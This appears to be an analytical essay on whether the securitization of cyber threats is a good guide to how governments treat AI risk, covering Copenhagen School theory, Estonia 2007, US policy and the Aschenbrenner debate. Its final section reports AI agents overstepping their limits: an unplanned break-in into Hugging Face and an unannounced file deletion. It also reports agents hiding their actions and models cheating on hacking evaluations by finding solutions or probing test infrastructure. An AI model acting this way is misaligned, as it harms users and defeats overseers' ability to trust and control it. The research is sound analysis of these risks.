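# Where the securitization of cyber threats misleads as a guide to AI risk

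## What is securitization, and what does the cyber case lead us to expect for AI?

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so successfully that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars. The standard statement of the theory, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998), argues that security is a particular type of politics, which people can apply to economies, societies and the natural environment as well as to armies and borders. From the 1990s on, governments applied it to cyber threats, which work through computers and networks. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). A forecast for AI based on the cyber record would be wrong in places, and finding them requires first setting out the forecast, which takes some theory and history.

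The Copenhagen School holds that calling something a security threat is an act, like making a bet or a promise. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, uses immigration as one example. Once a politician with enough standing calls it a threat to national security, it goes from a low priority to a matter that needs action at the border. Issues fall on a scale. At one end, nobody debates them in public. In the middle, governments argue over them and spend money on them in the usual way. At the far end, officials deal with them fast and may break rules they would otherwise have to obey. The argument that moves an issue to the far end has a recognizable form. Fichtner (2018), in *What kind of cyber security*, quotes the Copenhagen School's version: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant."

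*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) uses the cyberattacks on Estonia in the spring of 2007 to show how securitization works. The government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial out of a park in central Tallinn had angered much of the country's ethnic Russian minority. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic, taking down those of the president, parliament, several government agencies, the news media and the two largest banks.

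Estonian officials were the securitizing actor, the person or body that declares the threat. The threat was the attacks, which they blamed on Russia. The referent object, the thing said to need protection, was Estonia's independence and national identity. A government IT consultant spoke of an attempt to send the country "back to the Stone Age". The audience, those who must accept the claim before exceptional measures become legitimate, was above all Estonia's NATO allies. The exceptional measure was Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which the allies treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all.

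The allies did not go that far. NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent cyber security teams, but Estonia's defence minister complained that NATO did not define cyberattacks as clear military action. Estonia's case was hard to make, partly because nobody could prove who was behind the attacks. Officials said at first that they had traced them to addresses in the Russian presidential administration, but Russia denied it, and a further wave came from hijacked computers in some 50 countries. The attackers also did not get into the systems that run electricity or traffic, and it is hard to present an hour without online banking as a war. Hansen and Nissenbaum call the result at least a partial success, which seems fair because newspapers abroad took up the talk of a first war in cyberspace and NATO changed its policy. If the audience had rejected the claim outright, theorists would call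 it only a "securitizing move".

### Safety and security

The alarm in Estonia was about an adversary, but not every alarm is. Much of the comparison with AI depends on distinguishing safety from security, which ordinary speech mixes up. Safety is protection from harm of any origin, while security is protection from an adversary. These definitions follow the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which gives aviation and nuclear engineering as examples of safety and airport checks as an example of security. The distinction is a stipulation. According to *Meaning of security*, a study of the concept, dictionaries use the word "safety" to define security, and Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both.

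Computers can fail people with or without an attack. A few weeks after the attacks on Estonia, a server broke down at the Danish Medicines Agency, which routes every prescription in Denmark from doctor to pharmacy, and 20,000 Danes did not get their medication. Hansen and Nissenbaum mention the episode in passing. No attacker or foreign power was involved, so there was nobody to deter, but for patients who went without their medication, the failure was much worse than a defaced government website.

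AI risks divide in the same way. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend, and it doesn't require anyone to act maliciously. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, read the new mission as covering only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It objected that this was like ignoring whether an aeroplane is safe and worrying only about who the pilot is. This is a critic's reading of a mission statement, and a name is easy to change, but the history of cyber policy would lead us to expect this kind of step.

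### How cyber became a security matter

Computer scientists were using the phrase "cyber security" in the early 1990s, and the 1991 American report *Computers at Risk* warned that terrorists could attack through computers. President Clinton (1996), in *Executive Order 13010*, set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure, such as the power grids, banks, pipelines and telephone networks the country depends on. The commission issued its report, *Critical Foundations*, the next year, according to Federal Times' *The wake up call* (2016). In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, treated the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempted securitization but set them aside because hacking had "no cascading effects on other security issues". They saw no need for a cyber sector, by which they meant a field of security with its own kinds of threat and referent object.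 Governments nevertheless treated cyber threats as a security issue. The Bush administration published *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in February 2003 and gave the new Department of Homeland Security much of the work. After the attacks on Estonia in 2007, NATO adopted a cyber defence policy, created an authority to manage it and backed a research centre in Tallinn. In 2016 it added cyberspace to land, sea and air as a domain that it must defend, as Olteanu (2024) recounts in *The Copenhagen School’s widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity*.

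This may not amount to securitization in the strict sense. Hansen and Nissenbaum take the commission, the strategy and the Tallinn centre as evidence that it succeeded, but commissions and strategy papers are ordinary politics. Clinton stated in the order that it was not intended to change any existing statutes, and he limited the commission to one year. *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* accepted a federal role only where its benefits outweighed its costs.

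Exceptional measures did appear in digital surveillance and data-mining, which governments defended after September 2001 by appeal to the War on Terror. Burton and Lain (2020), in *Desecuritising cybersecurity*, describe how military and intelligence agencies came to lead on cyber threats in many countries. They regret that, as a result, the agencies classified too much and tension between government and the private sector persisted. The American record therefore has a public layer of partnership and advice, and a more secretive layer that looks much more like what the theory predicts. Anyone who uses the cyber case as a guide should say which layer they mean.

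### Three patterns in the cyber alarm

Hansen and Nissenbaum wanted to know what makes cyber alarms different from other security talk, and they found three patterns.

Hansen and Nissenbaum took the word "hypersecuritization" from Buzan, who used it for a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. They dropped the exaggeration from the definition, because calling a threat exaggerated assumes that somebody knows its real size. They use the word for security talk based on sudden, cascading disasters that have not yet happened. Their best example is a 1996 exercise by RAND, an American policy research institute. In its scenario, Russians rob Western banks electronically, viruses crash planes and trains, power fails at airbases, and cash machines and news broadcasts malfunction.

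Nuclear planners who imagined the worst could point to Hiroshima. Cyber planners had no such event, so they spoke by analogy of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Without a precedent, sceptics can call the whole threat hype, but they cannot show that such a disaster will never happen, and the harm would be enormous if they were wrong. In the scenarios, a cyber disaster also happens all at once, whereas environmental damage usually builds up over years, which leaves time to argue.

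Everyday security practices link a cyber catastrophe to ordinary life. A Russian raid on Western banks sounds more likely to someone who has already had to cancel a credit card. These practices also give citizens two roles, as partners in defence and as liabilities, because attackers can take over a careless person's computer and use it against everyone else. In 2003 the White House told every American who depends on cyberspace to secure their own part of it. FBI officials suggested that computer owners should need licences, as drivers do.

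Technification means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can judge, and therefore as politically neutral. Few voters or ministers can check a claim about a flaw in a network, and military or commercial secrecy hides much of the evidence. This gives computer scientists the authority to speak about the unknown, and politicians can rely on that authority. Securitization takes the issue out of ordinary politics, and technification then removes it further by leaving it to experts. The Copenhagen School generally favours desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary public argument. Hansen and Nissenbaum warn that giving a frightening issue to engineers may calm people without reopening that argument, which people who dislike security talk tend to miss.

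Critics have since challenged parts of this account. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, point out that some of the warnings have come true. Hackers got into Ukrainian power grids, and thieves used computers to rob the central bank of Bangladesh. Lacy and Prince agree that scholars should challenge inflated threats, but they worry as much about dangers experts overlook. They call this "organized irresponsibility", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a condition in which officials, managers and researchers settle among themselves what counts as rational and safe.

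Olteanu denies that cyber is a distinct sector, because a sector needs its own referent objects and actors and cyber has neither. People want to protect networks because of the army, the state, the banks or something else they already worried about. Having dedicated agencies and strategies doesn't make cyber a sector either, since terrorism has them too and nobody treats it as one. On this reading, Estonia's leaders in 2007 were raising their usual alarm about Russia, which they believed had found a new way to attack, rather than an alarm about cyberspace. In a 2018 interview that Olteanu cites, Buzan said that there was "nothing set in stone about sectors".

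The label matters less for the comparison with AI than a point on which the two sides agree. Hansen and Nissenbaum also hold that a threat to "the network" moves politicians only when somebody ties it to the state, society or the economy.

### Five expectations for AI

Someone who knew only the cyber record would, on this report's reading, expect governments to do five things about AI. The list is an original inference, not a published finding. It relies on American documents, and Hansen and Nissenbaum concede a Western bias in their own material. The list might look different in China or Belarus, where governments have treated the free flow of information itself as the threat.

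1. The nation and its economy become the protected object. Clinton defined critical infrastructures as those whose loss would weaken "the defense or economic security of the United States". In 2003 the drafters of *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* called a healthy cyberspace "essential to our economy and our national security". They knew perfectly well that the network was global, and they still wrote about one country. Securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, usually humanity, has its own name, macrosecuritization, and this was not it.

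2. Attention settles on hostile people. Clinton's definition of cyber threats covers attacks and nothing else. All three strategic objectives of 2003 concern cyber attacks: prevent them, be less vulnerable to them, recover from them quickly. Bush (2003), in *Statement on the National Strategy To Secure Cyberspace*, promised protection from "those who would do us harm". It did not have to go this way. In the mid-1990s Richard Hundley and Robert Anderson wrote about "cyberspace safety", by which they meant the danger from computer systems that behave unpredictably with no attacker involved. The Dutch security ministry's 2011 definition of cyber security, which Fichtner quotes, takes in malfunction and failure as well as misuse. American policy had the wider idea available and went with the narrower one.

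3. Governments treat private owners as victims and partners. Private firms owned much of the infrastructure, so Clinton called cooperation with them essential and gave the commission an advisory committee of up to ten people from the private sector. The administration's view in 2003 was that firms were "best equipped" to respond to cyber threats. It expected the market itself to provide "the major impetus" for better security, as the policy chapter of *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* has it. Firms did not get off entirely free. The drafters listed poor oversight of technological products among the causes of vulnerability, and Hansen and Nissenbaum see the partnership as, among other things, a way for government to spread the financial and political burden. But a bank in this picture is something that attackers rob. It is not where the danger comes from.

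4. Expert authority takes the issue out of political dispute. This is technification carried over to a new subject, and even for cyber it came true only in part. Privacy advocates and cyber-libertarians fought hard against surveillance. Their quarrel, though, was mostly with what the state might do to citizens in the name of the threat. People outside computer science had a much harder time disputing the threat itself.

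5. The state can pay for defence without enlarging the hazard. The drafters of *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* wanted federal money for research that would help firms secure their own systems, and it is hard to see how a better-protected power station makes cyberattacks worse. This is the shakiest of the five. Burton and Lain argue that states, in reaching for control over what they feared from the internet, aggravated many of the problems they meant to solve. One of their examples is Stuxnet, the virus that hit Iran's nuclear programme: it got loose on the internet, other people took it apart and reused it, and Iran went on to build offensive capabilities of its own. Lacy and Prince quote a similar complaint from Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, and Robert Knake, who wrote in 2010 that the United States was preparing for offensive cyber war while keeping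 policies that left it impossible to defend. So the expectation holds for spending on defence. It does not hold for weapons, and the agencies that do the one often do the other.

### What counts as a disanalogy

Securitization theory is about how people come to see something as a threat, and mostly leaves aside whether the threat is as bad as they think. In E-IR's example of the Islamic State group, theorists do not dispute that the group exists or that it organized attacks in Europe. They ask how leaders turned those attacks into a war. This helps predict what a government will say next, but not whether its measures will work. According to *Meaning of security*, most passengers on the Titanic were convinced that the ship was unsinkable. Explaining how they came to believe this would not show whether the hull was sound.

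A comparison of AI with cyber therefore has to separate differences in how people talk about the threat from differences in what the measures do once a government adopts them. The first kind includes whom people claim to protect, whom they blame, and whose claims they trust. The two kinds are connected, because the way a problem is described limits the responses people consider. Fichtner's example is cyber security understood as data protection, which allows only responses that protect data. Likewise, an official who thinks the danger from AI comes from hostile users will choose measures against hostile users.

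But the cyber record can be right about how people talk about AI and wrong about the effects of that talk, or the reverse. The renaming of the British institute suggests that talk about AI may already be following the cyber pattern of focusing on hostile people, which fits the second expectation as a prediction about talk. What people say can't show whether measures against perpetrators would catch a system that goes wrong without one.

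AI and cyber threats differ in many ways, most of which do not matter here. A difference counts as a disanalogy only if it makes one of the five expectations fail. An expectation can fail because governments do not behave as the cyber record predicts, or because they do but the results differ from what the record would lead us to expect. For example, the most capable AI models are vastly more expensive to build than a computer virus. That alone does not make any expectation fail. But if the expense means that a handful of companies own the systems that others fear, then a government that treats those companies as victims and partners has misidentified the source of the danger, and the third expectation may fail.

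## Is AI presented as a threat to a nation or to humanity?

The first expectation drawn from the cyber record was that governments would treat the nation and its economy as the thing to protect. This took effort with cyber threats, because few people would go to war over a network for its own sake. The political scientist Ronald Deibert found four separate arguments about cyber security, each with its own referent object, or thing to be protected: the nation, the regime in power, the private person and the network itself. Hansen and Nissenbaum think Deibert separated them too sharply. In the debate over digital surveillance, for example, officials spoke for the nation and citizens' groups spoke for privacy, but both were arguing about what a liberal state owes the individual.

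Cyber warnings kept coming back to the nation, although they could have been made on behalf of the whole planet. Hansen and Nissenbaum compare them to environmental warnings, which are made on the planet's behalf, and point out that both emphasize irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a species or the permanent loss of a digital system. The Copenhagen School observed in 1998 that middle-sized groups, such as states and nations, make the most durable referent objects. Humanity as a whole has no rival, and Buzan and Wæver suggested in 2009 that middle-sized groups work better as referent objects because having a rival strengthens their members' sense of who they are.

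### Two alarms about AI

Respected figures warned early that AI could threaten humanity as a whole. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese and Western scientists issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Beijing statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". By then, Washington had been producing documents about AI and China for years.

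In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure this split in the United States. They collected 25 speech acts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. Speech acts here are documents and public statements by people with enough authority to shape opinion. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

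They sorted the results by two grammars of securitization. Threat-based securitization names an enemy and justifies emergency measures, including secrecy. Risk-based securitization names conditions that could cause harm and justifies precautions, such as safety margins. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people trade off one good against another. Two of the 25 texts were ordinary politics. One of these, a 2024 State Department statement, named no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

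The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, used the threat-based grammar. Its report, cited by the study in its 2019 interim version, mentions China 696 times. Militarization accounts for 10.67% of the report's codings and regulation for 3.34%. President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI has nearly the opposite emphasis, with 1.60% for militarization and 20.32% for regulation. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report has a larger share for militarization than either, at 43.7%.

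The codes that appeared together fit the same division. Across the corpus, "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". "Control" appeared with "catastrophic" 41 times and with "adversary" 13 times. People who wrote about militarization mostly had an opponent in mind, and people who worried about catastrophe mostly wrote about keeping control.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast to each body's job, which led a defence commission to look for enemies and a White House drafting rules for agencies to look for hazards. They also consider party politics, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, but find too little evidence to decide.

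Still, the commission and the order both sought to protect the nation. The order lists the pressing risks as those in biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure "and other national security dangers". A cautious, regulatory text can focus on the nation as much as a hawkish one does. The two grammars indicate much more about how Washington meant to respond than about whom it meant to protect. In their choice of referent object, the American government texts match the cyber record.

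Most of the technical texts are written on behalf of humanity rather than a nation, and they call for action across borders. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice as risk-based, because they ask governments to make AI part of their normal agendas. They class the extinction statement as threat-based, because it puts AI beside nuclear war, which governments have long treated as exceptional. Some texts take a national view instead. *Project 2025*, a programme drawn up by American conservative think tanks, called for the United States to stop helping the Chinese Communist Party with AI.

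The study is better evidence that the split exists than of how large it is. The authors chose the 25 texts by hand, and the most striking numbers come from comparing two documents whose writers had different jobs. They report no test of whether a second coder would have tagged the passages the same way. Although the study is about the United States, its evidence that AI is presented as a threat to humanity relies on three statements from international meetings. Some of the readings are also generous. For example, the authors count a magazine article that rejects talk of extinction as also defending humanity, though the sentence they quote mentions only "the public and policymakers". The corpus ends before 2025, so it doesn't cover Trump's second term.

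### Why alarms on behalf of humanity tend to fail

A macrosecuritization is an alarm on a larger scale than the state, and it organizes smaller alarms beneath it, as the Cold War made local quarrels part of a single conflict. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in his 2023 doctoral dissertation why states so seldom take extraordinary action for the survival of humanity. According to the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, his answer was that no world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the great powers decide. They can agree if they come to see a danger as a threat to everyone, but if each sees it as a matter of national security, they fear their rivals more than the danger and put their own power first.

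Sears named three conditions that determine whether a danger is treated as a threat to the nation or to humanity: how stable the distribution of power is, how much domestic influence the people warning of each kind of threat have, and what leaders believe about the threat. The dissertation tests this on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014.

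Two of these cases are finished and one is still under way. The treaty on biological weapons complicates the thesis. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states first gave up their programmes out of national interest and negotiated afterwards. The United States wanted to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries. So one of the better outcomes among Sears's cases began with a national motive. The thesis can still hold if the outcome depends on whether governments fear the weapon more than they fear each other, but then the words "national security" in a speech are a poor warning sign.

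Rivalry between states may cause both the description of AI as a national threat and the failure to cooperate. If so, changing the description would achieve little. A speech cannot change the distribution of power, which is Sears's first condition.

### Aschenbrenner and Futerman

This question became practical in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He thinks whoever has it first would gain a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear weapons. He therefore argues that the United States must lead on behalf of the free world, that the government must eventually run the work as a national project, and that the laboratories must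 keep their secrets from China. In his view, the lead would have to be a year or two, rather than a month or two, to leave time to make the systems safe. He briefly dismisses the idea of pausing AI development.

Gideon Futerman, who writes about existential risk, drew on Sears's thesis to attack Aschenbrenner's essay that summer. By Futerman's count, the essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three concern the race with China and only one clearly concerns the danger to humanity from AI. Futerman also objects that Aschenbrenner presents a choice as a forecast, since a national project on that scale would happen only if enough people came to believe that national survival depended on it, and the essay tries to persuade them.

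Futerman also doubts that a government would ever use its lead to make time for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb effort had failed, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a missile gap that did not exist. Scientists who wanted international control of the bomb lost their influence once the security establishment took over the work. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival that saw it coming would have a reason to strike first, so both sides should have an interest in not building it.

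Several readers agreed that Aschenbrenner had not shown the national path to be inevitable, but pointed out that Futerman had not shown securitization on behalf of humanity to be possible. One asked why it would be feasible for AI in particular, since AI is an unusual technology and historical analogies may not carry over. Another noted that Futerman had called a victory for the national story harmful "definitionally", because Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes the failure to deal with a threat. Futerman conceded that this was badly put. A third asked what options remained if neither a shared alarm nor a pause was likely, given that national security officials might be the only people with influence over a Republican government.

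Futerman admitted to not having fully argued the case for feasibility, but replied that the national frame does not become the second-best option just because the first choice fails. Governments can regulate AI without declaring an emergency. This is the strongest point in the exchange, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who thank Futerman for comments, argue something similar. The 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug makers and aircraft manufacturers follow similar rules that no one justifies as a matter of survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do think that a regime in which governments register and control every system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

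The two men also disagree about the technology. Aschenbrenner believes that researchers could work out within months how to make superintelligence safe, if a lead gave them the time. A reader who shares that belief has much less reason to fear presenting AI as a threat to a nation than one who thinks the problem may take decades.

### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether treating a danger as a threat to humanity is as generous as it looks. They were responding to Sears, who had proposed humankind as the proper object of security policy. They argue that somebody has to decide who belongs to humanity and what protecting it requires, and that past empires that spoke for civilization left whole peoples out. Whoever defines the danger gains power over everyone else. They fear that "a global security elite" would in practice run security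 for humanity, and that this would extend existing hierarchies between states.

They also worry about treating risks like threats. A threat is specific and close, while a risk is only a condition under which harm might happen, and such conditions are everywhere. If a government may take emergency measures against mere risks, and on behalf of the whole species, it is hard to say where they should end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, in which fear of destructive technology leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

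Hobson and Corry warn that risk-based language could help security powers spread into everyday life, though they cite no AI measure that has had this effect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend the same language, partly because it suits agreements between countries. Hobson and Corry's argument therefore weakens any simple preference for presenting AI as a threat to humanity. Cyber policy was less likely to spread security powers in this way, because a government that claims to protect only its own citizens has a weaker excuse for policing those of other countries.

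### When a national measure protects other countries

Whether AI is presented as a threat to a nation or to humanity may matter less than the measures that follow. Buzan and Wæver distinguish two ways a national alarm can be linked to a wider one. The link is positive when states recognize a common danger, and negative when each treats the other as the danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply this distinction to AI.

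A government that fears terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen can require AI developers to limit what their models will do in biology. It can also require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. It does this to protect its own citizens, but if these measures stop the pathogen from being built, they protect people in other countries too. Other governments have the same motive, because they all want to keep such weapons out of private hands.

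Protecting model weights is harder to classify as a response to a national threat or to a threat to humanity. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The US government might order American companies to guard their weights purely out of rivalry with China, which would lose the chance to steal them. Yet the same security measures would also protect the weights from criminals and terrorists, and may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities generally.

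Other measures do damage. A government that treats AI mainly as a way to beat a rival will probably build it into its armed forces, spend more on the race and take fewer precautions, leaving the rival little reason to sign any agreement. In the extreme case, a state losing the race might attack its rival's data centres.

A useful test is whether a measure still helps once the rival adopts it too. DNA screening passes because two countries that screen are safer than one, but a crash programme to beat a rival to superintelligence fails. The test may also explain why treating cyber threats as national threats did limited harm as long as governments stuck to defence. A neighbour with well-protected computers is no threat, and is one less source of hijacked machines. This explanation is an inference from the two literatures, neither of which makes it.

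*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes a related point about nuclear weapons. National security and humanity's security are often intertwined, and a policy that ends in the collapse of civilization also fails by national standards. Governments accept this in principle but find it hard to act on when a rival may not.

### Which way AI is moving

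Since 2025 some of the people who warned of a threat to humanity have started to make their case in national terms. The clearest example is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). One of its authors, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, and another, Eric Schmidt, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses loss of control over AI in a chapter on national security, alongside strategic competition and terrorism, and proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness as remedies. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to China by three American policy practitioners shortly before a summit there in May. They presented loss of control as a common cause, and also as "the American case".

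AI companies have also used the language of national security, but to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines how they answered the federal government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon wrote that open markets best served "our economic and national security interests", pairing the economy with national security as the cyber documents of 1996 and 2003 did. Once leadership in AI is treated as a matter of national survival, the argument goes, almost any rule looks like help for China.

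European and Chinese official texts on AI, like American ones, do not closely associate safety with humanity. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, and scores how much more often each word appears near "safety" than chance would predict. The highest-scoring word was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. "Humanity" was not among the top five in any of the three. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three share a vocabulary but do not use it to refer to the same thing. However, they compare a European statute with American executive orders and Chinese strategy papers, so part of the difference may come from the kind of document.

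The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Britain. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. The proposal has four guardrails: AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

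The same announcement also covers cyber security. Attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools, and Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences and promised an upgrade to "the country's cyber defences". He spoke for humans in general when discussing AI, but for Britain when discussing cyber attacks. This is a clear example of how the two alarms differ, although it comes from a single press release.

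The compact is at most a mild macrosecuritization. Its disclosure and outside checks are precautions, closer to the scientists' statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice than to emergency measures. The alarm behind it is more serious. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Even so, Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A sceptic could read the appeal to all nations as a way to delay a harder decision at home.

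Britain also cannot deliver the agreement alone. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has offered the country as an honest broker. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that a broker needs the United States and China to take part, which is the same condition Sears sets.

The US and Chinese governments have moved a little closer on AI. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to China's account of the talks, the two sides would jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, *‘Always under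 human control’*, 2026). That gives them a shared enemy in third parties who misuse AI, but leaves open whether they also regard AI itself as a danger.

People who know official talks between the US and China expect little of them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports how veterans of those talks and specialists in AI safety rated 12 possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the veterans gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, and one of those was nuclear risk, on which the countries already had an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the talks to technical matters such as cyber threats and unreliable systems, and exclude export controls. Their advice may well be right, and it amounts to cooperating where the two countries are not rivals.

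The first expectation therefore only partly holds for AI. The cyber record gave no reason to expect that leading scientists would warn of a threat to humanity, or that heads of government would repeat the warning at a summit and put it on the G20's agenda. This difference has lasted more than three years, and if anything the warning has spread from scientists to politicians. But the United States has always framed the threat as one to the nation, even in the cautious order of 2023, and many of those who want Washington's attention now do the same. The cyber record is still the better guide to what the American government will protect. The four guardrails do not test this, because none of them requires a government to give up an advantage over a rival.

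## What changes when the threat may be the system itself and not a human attacker?

American cyber policy assumed an attacker. The second expectation for AI, that attention will focus on hostile people, is based on that record. But a misaligned model can do as much damage as a hostile person without anyone intending it, and it is not obvious how much of the usual response to a cyberattack would still work then.

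Defenders usually respond to a cyberattack by finding the intruder, working out who it is, deterring or punishing whoever was behind it, and closing the hole that let them in. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took most of these steps in July 2026 after a break-in. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it removed the intruder, closed the flaws, changed the compromised credentials, brought in forensic experts and told law enforcement. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

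### A thief and an agent

Suppose a thief steals an engineer's password, logs in to a company's shared storage and deletes a large file that a team is using. Now suppose the company gives an AI agent access to the same storage and asks it to free up space, and the agent deletes the same file without telling anyone. The team loses its file in both cases. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file in this way in a safety test that Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

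A security team can look for signs that the thief has no right to be there, such as a login from a strange place or an account that opens files it has never touched before. The agent's login is genuine and it had permission to delete files, so a log of its actions would look fine to anyone who didn't know that another team still needed the file it deleted. To find the problem, somebody has to check whether the agent did what people wanted, which access records don't show.

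Users' complaints suggest that most misbehaviour by agents doesn't look like a break-in. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports. An AI classifier labelled 17.2% of them as destructive actions, but only 6.6% as unauthorized access and 1.4% as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the reports, and about 40% describe no real damage. Still, a defender who watched only for intruders would miss most of what these users complained about.

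AI agents sometimes hide what they have done, as a human attacker would. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and was deceptive in some way.

The agents that reached Hugging Face were ordinary intruders there, and the company caught them with the help of its own AI tools, but at OpenAI they were authorized. Agents had been passing messages to one another through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI software store, since May, and they caused an outage there in early July, before the break-in. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the later behaviour as unsafe. If so, such behaviour can be detected, but only where a system is set up to judge what agents do as well as whether they have access.

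Attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack, matters to governments because they need to know whom to retaliate against. Estonia couldn't establish this after the cyberattacks of 2007. A thief who uses an engineer's stolen password appears to be the engineer. When a company's own AI agent causes the harm by taking a shortcut, the company knows which model it used and who gave it the task. It doesn't know why the model took the shortcut, and the answer lies somewhere in the model's training.

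For an outside victim, attribution may be as hard as ever. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face could say only that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end. The answer came five days later, when OpenAI acknowledged its part. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, so even then there was no enemy to name. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese laboratory that kept quiet, the victim's government might well have mistaken an accident for an act of state.

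The third step is to deter or punish. Threats work on people who know about them, care about what they could lose and are able to choose otherwise. Experiments can partly show whether threats affect a model, and *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes close to testing this. It gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Under the harshest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the rate at which models tended to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

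That is a large drop, and a police force would welcome it. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. The harshest instructions combined a threat with a clearer statement of the rules, so the result does not show that any model responded to the threat. The models may have just better understood what Kouremetis wanted.

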